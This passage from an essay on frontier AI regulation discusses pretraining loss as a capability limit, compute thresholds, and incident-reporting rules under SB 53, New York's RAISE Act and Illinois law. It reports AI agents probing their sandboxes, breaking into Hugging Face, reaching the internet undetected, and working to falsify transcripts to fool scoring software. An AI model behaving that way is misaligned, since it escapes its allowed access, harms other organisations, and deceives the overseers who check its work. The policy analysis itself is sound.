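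None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a good rule is worth having even if it also benefits the company that proposed it. A better reason for suspicion is that outsiders have to rely on information the company controls. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. That concern may well be valid, which makes the problem difficult for any scheme of outside evaluation.

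### Measuring the frontier

A rule about "significantly more capable" models needs a measure of capability. In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of pᵢ at each of N points in a text, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is e^L. Suppose there are only two points, and the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have a lower perplexity.

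Pachocki suggested that companies agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he thinks a full pacing system would have to make up for loss's drawbacks as a limit.

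Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's agents became more likely to probe their sandboxes, and a limit on loss wouldn't have caught this. Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

Lifland would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because nobody can yet reliably judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms can get more capability out of the same amount of it.

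### What state laws require after an incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses a computing threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with efficient enough algorithms could therefore build a very capable model that the law doesn't cover. The state can revise the definition, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

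SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

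The Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Nobody was hurt, and although the agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, they said they were trying to fool the scoring software, not people. But a government should surely hear about a break-in at another company by more than a thousand agents, so the law seems to have a gap.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It covers large developers of frontier models, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

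A short deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, which would have met either state's deadline. But its agents had first reached the internet 55 days before that discovery.

The three laws also leave the main decisions to the companies. Each developer writes its own safety framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. After an incident it has to file a report, but it decides whether to stop the run, what to repair and when to start again. Illinois goes slightly further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. If a company has written rules for stopping a run, an auditor could then check whether it followed them.
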